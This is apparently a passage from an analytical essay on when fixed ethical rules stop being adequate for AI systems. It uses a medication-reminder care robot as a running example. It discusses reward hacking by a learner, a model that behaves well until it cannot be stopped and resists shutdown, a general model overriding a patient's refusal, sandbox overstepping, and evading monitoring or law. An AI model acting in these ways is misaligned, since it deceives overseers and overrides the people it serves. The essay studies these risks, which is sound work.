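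One of those limits has a loophole. The software blocks reminders after a refusal, but only if the model records the refusal. A model biased toward treating "not now" as a postponement could keep the limit from ever applying. Giving the patient a "no" button that signals the software directly would partly close the loophole, but it would not help a patient who can't press it.

A list of permitted actions also can't make the assistant act. The model breaks no limit if it never calls the nurse, and a patient with a bad reaction may go unnoticed. The manufacturer can add a timer that calls the nurse whenever a dose is four hours overdue, whatever the model has decided. The timer follows an explicit rule of the kind machine ethicists have always written, and it runs in simple software that doesn't search for anything.

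Someone must also check that the limits are enforced in practice. The security exercises were designed with a boundary, but a single configuration mistake removed it. An engineer could have the device attempt a forbidden action every morning, such as contacting an outside address, and shut the device down if the attempt succeeds.

Most of the burden of this protection would fall on the staff. Whenever a patient needs something that isn't on the list, the assistant can only call the nurse. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that unnecessary alerts can take a care worker away from a patient who needs help more. Reducing the workload is also one of the main reasons for buying such a robot. In a home with 40 residents, two extra calls a day for each resident, at five minutes a call, would take six hours and 40 minutes of a nurse's time. The manager would soon ask the manufacturer to let the assistant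 handle some of those calls itself, in its own words.

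## Where rules are said to stop being adequate

A manufacturer that lets the assistant talk to residents in its own words needs to know whether the old rules will still be enough. Several writers have proposed a point at which rules stop working, but they disagree about what to measure. Machine ethicists asked whether designers could still predict the machine's behavior, while the early alignment critics compared its intelligence with a person's. Later proposals are based on particular abilities, the size of the moral problem, or how engineers built the machine.

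### When designers can no longer predict the machine

In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach says that designers can settle a machine's responses in advance while it works in a limited setting and they can foresee every situation. He calls this operational morality. Once they can no longer predict how the machine will behave with new inputs, it needs functional morality, which means that it takes moral considerations into account itself when it chooses an action.

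Wallach and Colin Allen developed these terms in their book *Moral Machines* and place machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has some ethical sensitivity, because its maker had children's safety in mind, but no autonomy. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity. MedEthEx, the Andersons' advice program, has a lot of sensitivity and little autonomy, since it weighs duties but leaves the decision to a person. Wallach and Allen count the hammer and the lock as operational at most, and the autopilot and MedEthEx as functional.

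The threshold exists because nobody can write a response to a situation they haven't foreseen. In a later talk, Wallach said that existing systems commonly work in closed contexts, and that difficulties begin when they move into open ones or become sophisticated enough to surprise their designers. One of his examples is a homebound patient who refuses the medicine a robot brings.

Beyond this threshold, a machine needs more than ready-made responses, but it can still use ethical rules. An explicit principle for weighing duties, like the Andersons', can provide functional morality, though Wallach and Allen also considered machines that learn morality from experience. So for Wallach, crossing the threshold is a reason to build more ethics into the machine.

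His description combines predicting what a machine will do with predicting what situations it will meet, and one can be possible without the other. A computer can list all the reminder robot's responses, but nobody can list everything that might happen to the patient. A chess program's designers know every kind of situation it can meet but can't predict its moves, and it still never breaks the rules of chess. Knowing whether a machine's behaviour is predictable is therefore not enough to establish whether rules are adequate for it.

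Engineers could test whether a machine had crossed the threshold by writing down what they expect it to do with unfamiliar inputs and counting how often they are wrong. They would need about 3,000 trials without a wrong prediction to be 95% confident that they would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. The result would apply only to homes like those in the trials.

### Human-level ability

The early alignment critics expected rules to fail when a machine became smarter than the people who wrote them. Yampolskiy and Fox limit their discussion of safety to AIs at "a roughly human level of ability or above", partly because this seems to be the lowest level at which anything can engineer a new type of intelligence. A machine that reached this level could improve itself and would probably soon pass it.

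That is a reason to expect rapid change above human level, but it doesn't show that rules are safe below it. The evolved programs and small traffic networks described earlier had almost no general intelligence, yet they got around their constraints or exploited their objectives.

It would also be hard to say when a machine had reached the threshold. Yampolskiy and Fox define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so a tester would have to compare the machine with people on many different tasks. A machine that still failed some of them might already have the abilities needed to exploit a particular loophole.

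One of Yampolskiy and Fox's examples suggests that some constraints could still work on machines smarter than humans. A scientist has designed two possible cures for cancer and can test each in about three years without an AI's help. The scientist asks the AI only which to test first. If it gives the worse answer, the cure arrives three years late. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that no confinement is perfect, because even tiny electrical currents connect the machine to the outside world. But if the machine can only choose between the two answers, this limit on the damage holds even if it is smarter than the scientist. Their statement that simple constraints have no value against smarter machines is therefore too broad.

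### Particular abilities instead of a level

In a short 2016 note, *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty*, Yudkowsky asked anyone predicting trouble from an AI to name the kind of ability that would cause it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* does this for a machine that resists being switched off. The machine would have to know that it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals once it is off. It would also have to plan backwards from its goals across many subjects, whereas a chess program plans backwards from winning only within chess.

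Some of these thresholds, such as knowing that an off-switch exists, don't depend on human ability, but others do. Arbital calls a machine "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when people can't effectively imagine or search the options open to it there. People can explore pure tic-tac-toe completely, so no machine can be uncontainable in it, but a machine can be uncontainable in any domain that depends on human psychology, including a conversation about a tablet.

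Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* deals most directly with rules. It describes a hypothetical machine that tries to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. When the programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid all such drugs, it plans to pay people to administer them. The article predicts this pattern when the machine is searching for ways to reach a goal, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar actions, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value.

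Of the three conditions, only the search is a fact about the machine, while the other two depend on the job and on what the designers know. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against playing in the centre can be complete, because people can check that no other square works the same way. Chess is too complicated to check like this, but its programmers can specify exactly what counts as winning, so they don't have to keep adding patches. People who write rules for giving medicine can neither check every alternative nor specify exactly what counts as success. The same search program could therefore be safe under a rule in one job and evade a similar rule in another.

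In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a machine designed to maximise something except for a list of penalised exceptions would fail. The design looked so hopeless to him that he doubted reasonable people would build it. Yudkowsky still expected advanced agents to maximise something over a complicated range of options.

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why good behaviour in a weak machine may not last. Let *V* measure what people really want, with zero as the result of never running the machine, and let *U* be what the machine pursues. The machine first chooses from a narrow set of plans, Π₁. Later it chooses from a wider set, Π₂. The trouble occurs when

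*V*(best plan in Π₁ by *U*) > 0, but *V*(best plan in Π₂ by *U*) < 0.

The objective *U* can stay the same. If it counts smiles, a weak machine may be able to get smiles only by doing its work well, but a stronger one might tickle people or drug them. Arbital adds that new options can come from equipment as well as intelligence, so a technician could take a machine past this threshold by connecting a cable.

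In another kind of context disaster, the machine understands what its programmers want to see and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Only a machine that can model people could do this. Watching its behaviour gives little protection because, as Yudkowsky points out, a con man planning a large theft would hand over five-dollar bills as readily as an honest person.

Engineers can test for abilities separately, for example by checking whether a machine can reach the internet or predict what a nurse would object to. But Arbital doesn't present its list as a set of warning signs to wait for, since designers may need a solution before the machine acquires the ability. One reader commented that control methods should work over a wide range of abilities. That would avoid having to identify when the machine becomes dangerous, but it is still only a goal.

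### The size of the moral problem

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, measure how much computation a moral problem demands. They represent the problem as a graph in which each node is a person or group that matters, and an edge joins two nodes if one can directly affect the other. The machine works with a simplified graph *G*, in which a single node may stand for several people. The graph's breadth is its number of nodes plus its number of edges:

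*b*(*G*) = |*V*| + |*E*|.

The *V* here is the set of nodes, not Arbital's measure of what people want. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead the machine works out the consequences. In the paper's basic cost model, a machine with computing budget *B* must satisfy

*αb* + *βbH*ᵖ ≤ *B*.

The constant *α* sets how much computation it takes to represent the problem, *β* sets how much it takes to look ahead, and *p*, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the computation grows as the machine looks further ahead. Suppose *α*, *β* and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 60. A patient, a nurse and a doctor joined by two edges have a breadth of 5, so the machine can look 11 steps ahead. At a breadth of 10, it can look 5 steps ahead. Ten people who all affect one another have a breadth of 55, so the machine can't look ahead at all.

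Kanwal and colleagues use "regret" for the value lost by not taking the best possible action. In their example, a social media moderator oversees two extremists, two moderates and a fifth user who connects them. If the moderator looks only two steps ahead, its best choice is to penalise the connector along with the extremists, but the connector's resentment then gradually spreads to everyone else. In the long run, penalising only the extremists scores −0.634 and penalising all three scores −0.955, so the short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator that classed the connector with the extremists would lose the same amount however far ahead it looked, because it would have to treat all three alike.

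In this framework, a machine using rule-based ethics discards every plan that breaks a rule and takes the best of those that remain. This saves work because the machine has fewer plans to compare. Kanwal and colleagues expect this approach to remain practical only at small to medium breadth and depth. With more people and more steps, the machine has more checks to make, and fewer plans, or in the extreme case none, pass them all. An engineer could observe both problems, since the machine would run out of time or report that it had no permitted plan.

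This limit does not come from loopholes. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the machine knows the true values and optimizes perfectly within its simplified graph. It would therefore usually reject a permitted action that harmed the patient, because the harm would lower the action's score. More computing power also helps, because it lets the machine check its rules over a larger problem. A hospital that exceeded this limit could get back within it by buying a faster computer. According to the loophole critique, by contrast, rules get less reliable as machines get stronger.

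A faster computer wouldn't help if no plan passed the filter, but that can happen only if the rules forbid stopping or require the machine to do something, such as prevent harm. If the rules only forbid actions and always allow the machine to stop and call a nurse, that plan will pass however many people are involved.

Kanwal and colleagues give no number for "medium", and they describe their placement of ethical theories as a caricature. They give a good reason to keep a rule-based machine's job small, but they don't specify where rules stop being adequate.

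### The claim that optimizers cannot respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that capability makes no difference. According to Sarma, a system responds to norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute, never trading them for other benefits ("incommensurability"), and can halt when it is about to cross one ("apophatic responsiveness").

Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback fail both conditions. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user earns 101, the model will give up accuracy. A refusal is also only a high-scoring answer. Sarma concludes that this holds "regardless of scale, capability, or date".

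If Sarma is right, whether rules are adequate depends on whether a machine maximises an objective, not on how capable it is. Rules would be inadequate for a tiny learner that maximises a reward, just as they would be for a superintelligence. A footnote allows a possible exception for designs based on logic, provided that maximising an objective doesn't determine everything they do.

The example about accuracy works only if pleasing the user can add enough points to outweigh the penalty for a false statement. If it can never add more than 10 points and a false statement always loses 100, no amount of pleasing will make up for a falsehood, even though everything goes into one score. Sarma rejects infinite penalties as mathematically unstable, but this penalty only has to exceed the largest possible gain. The greater difficulty is getting the scoring system to detect every falsehood.

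Another weakness in the argument is that a model trained to maximise a score doesn't necessarily maximise that score in use. A finished model doesn't ordinarily calculate a reward before each answer. Training selected its habits, much as a designer selects the shape of a bottle cap, and those habits may be bad.

Sarma's evidence is not decisive either. Sarma holds that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity to respond to norms, but never that it has this capacity. The evidence that machines lack it is behaviour such as flattering users, inventing facts and giving reasons that played no part in the conclusion. People do all these things too, yet Sarma treats them as having the capacity and failing to use it. Something other than the behaviour must therefore be the basis for treating machines differently.

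Even if Sarma is right about agency, rules may still be adequate in the sense used here, which requires only acceptable behaviour. Sarma describes a safety filter as managing an instrument from outside. But a patient who has said no needs the machine to leave her alone, and an external lock that reliably makes it do so is good enough. Sarma accepts that people can configure AI systems to follow rules, and recommends independent checks on every output with serious consequences. That advice could be useful even to a care home that rejects Sarma's argument about agency.

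### Law instead of values

The economist Robin Hanson argues that rules need not fail even when machines are far more capable than people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree would want low prices and protection from theft, and would not worry much about the inhabitants' values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, both sides can gain by trading. Once they are, people may have few skills to sell, but Hanson thinks they could live comfortably on what they own if the robots respected property rights. It would help if robots relied on the same law to keep peace among themselves. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that others need only be similar enough to people for trade, contracts and law to work.

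Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a superintelligence might not need the law. It could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything people offered in exchange for good behaviour. The state could not make it obey if it were far more powerful.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests when each side would be right. Law is stable when anyone who attacks a weaker party can expect everyone else to unite against them. This could protect people in a world with many powerful robots, provided the robots could not easily agree to exclude humans from the law. The protection fails once a single agent is stronger than all the others combined. The warning sign would be a concentration of power, whatever the level of intelligence. The essay also advises against separate laws for robots and people, because these would give the robots an obvious basis for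 uniting against people.

Hanson's law differs from a rule inside a machine because other parties enforce it. It can contain loopholes, as the window tax did, and still keep the peace. For a care robot, the law works mostly through the manufacturer, which, unlike the robot, has money to lose.

### Firm rules in a capable model

*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models. It mostly favours cultivating good judgment over clear rules and decision procedures, partly because Claude is highly capable. Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment without a rigid checklist. It still gives its models, which are among the most capable, a few firm rules.

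The constitution also contains hard constraints, things Claude should never do. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic explains the reasons for these constraints too, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

Anthropic kept firm rules for the cases where mistakes would do the most harm. A developer would have little reason to do this if rules became useless above some level of capability. The choice is sensible because a ban on helping with biological weapons, for example, affects few ordinary requests, and the model can always comply by declining.

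The constitution is still weak evidence against a threshold, because a developer's decision to use a rule doesn't show that the rule works. Its rules also work differently from the machine ethicists' rules. Azar reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and rank responses. The ban then depends on how the model interprets it, for example on whether the model classifies a question about a virus as a request for help with a weapon.

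Training of this kind can make gaps in the wording less important, since the model also learns what the rule is for. But a biased interpretation can defeat even a perfectly worded rule, as it did when Claude models wrongly concluded that real companies were simulations. A threshold for rules written in code therefore doesn't necessarily apply to rules that a model learns to interpret. Sarma would object that a learned principle is still only one influence on a score. The earlier sandbox tests partly fit both views. The newer models kept to their limits much more often without being less capable, but they still overstepped occasionally, so the limits were not absolute.

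### One rule in four machines

A hypothetical example makes the proposed thresholds easier to compare. A care home wants a machine to "remind, but respect refusal", and tries four machines with the same patient. The patient takes three tablets a day and dislikes the evening one because it makes her dizzy.

A timer rings when each tablet is due and stops if she presses "no". It cannot get around her refusal, but its flaw is that nobody finds out why she refused.

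A robot with six possible actions, like the Andersons', weighs the patient's refusal to take a tablet against the harm of a missed dose. It can warn her and then notify a nurse. It doesn't know about her dizziness, but the nurse may ask. Engineers can list the robot's response to every combination of perceptions, and none of its actions can force her to take the tablet.

**A learner** chooses when to remind her and which of twenty approved sentences to use. Once she says no, it must stay silent until the next dose. It earns a point each time her tablet tray records a dose, which happens whenever she lifts a tablet out. Suppose one reminder in 100 leads her to lift a tablet out without swallowing it. At three reminders a day, there is a 93% chance of this happening at least once in 90 days. Perhaps the learner says "Please check your tray" just before her favourite programme, and she picks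 up the tablet, puts it on the table and forgets it. The learner gets its point and says this more often. She never refuses, so it never breaks the rule, and it cannot distinguish lifting a tablet from swallowing one.

**A general model** has instructions to get her to take her prescribed doses, and can read the home's records and send messages. It finds a two-year-old note recording that she was confused during a fever. It reasons that the rule protects only patients who can decide for themselves, and advises the nurse to disregard her refusal. With the same abilities, it could notice that three other residents became dizzy on this tablet and ask the doctor about an alternative. Its instructions make the first course more likely, and its training may or may not prevent it.

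| Proposed threshold | First machine past it | Ability responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Designers can't foresee every situation (Wallach) | Timer | None, because the home itself is unpredictable |
| Designers can't predict the machine's behaviour (Wallach) | Learner | Learning in use |
| The machine searches a complicated domain for ways to reach a badly specified goal (Arbital) | Learner | Comparing options by trial and error, and learning in use |
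| The machine maximises a single score (Sarma) | Learner | None, because this depends on how engineers built it |
| People can't imagine all the machine's options (Arbital) | General model | Understanding rules and people, and acting on the world |
| The problem is too large for checking rules (Kanwal and colleagues) | General model | Acting on the world |
| The machine reaches human level (Yampolskiy and Fox) | Perhaps the general model | Understanding and planning, if they are good enough across many tasks |

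Giving the model a password to the records makes the moral problem much larger, even though the model becomes no more intelligent. A patient and a nurse joined by one edge have a breadth of 3. If the model can affect 40 residents and ten staff, and every member of staff can affect every resident, the breadth is 50 + 400 = 450.

Sarma's dividing line is hard to apply to the six-action robot. The robot doesn't add everything into one score, but it always performs its highest-ranked action and never simply halts. Hanson's law still covers all four machines, because none of them could resist the people who run the home.

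The first loophole appears in the learner, which understands far less than the general model and is nowhere near human level. A manufacturer that waited for human-level ability before reviewing its rule would miss the loophole. A manufacturer that watched for unpredictable behaviour would be more likely to catch it, but only if it checked during those 90 days. If it then stopped the robot from learning, the robot's behaviour would become predictable again, and the robot would keep asking her to check her tray.
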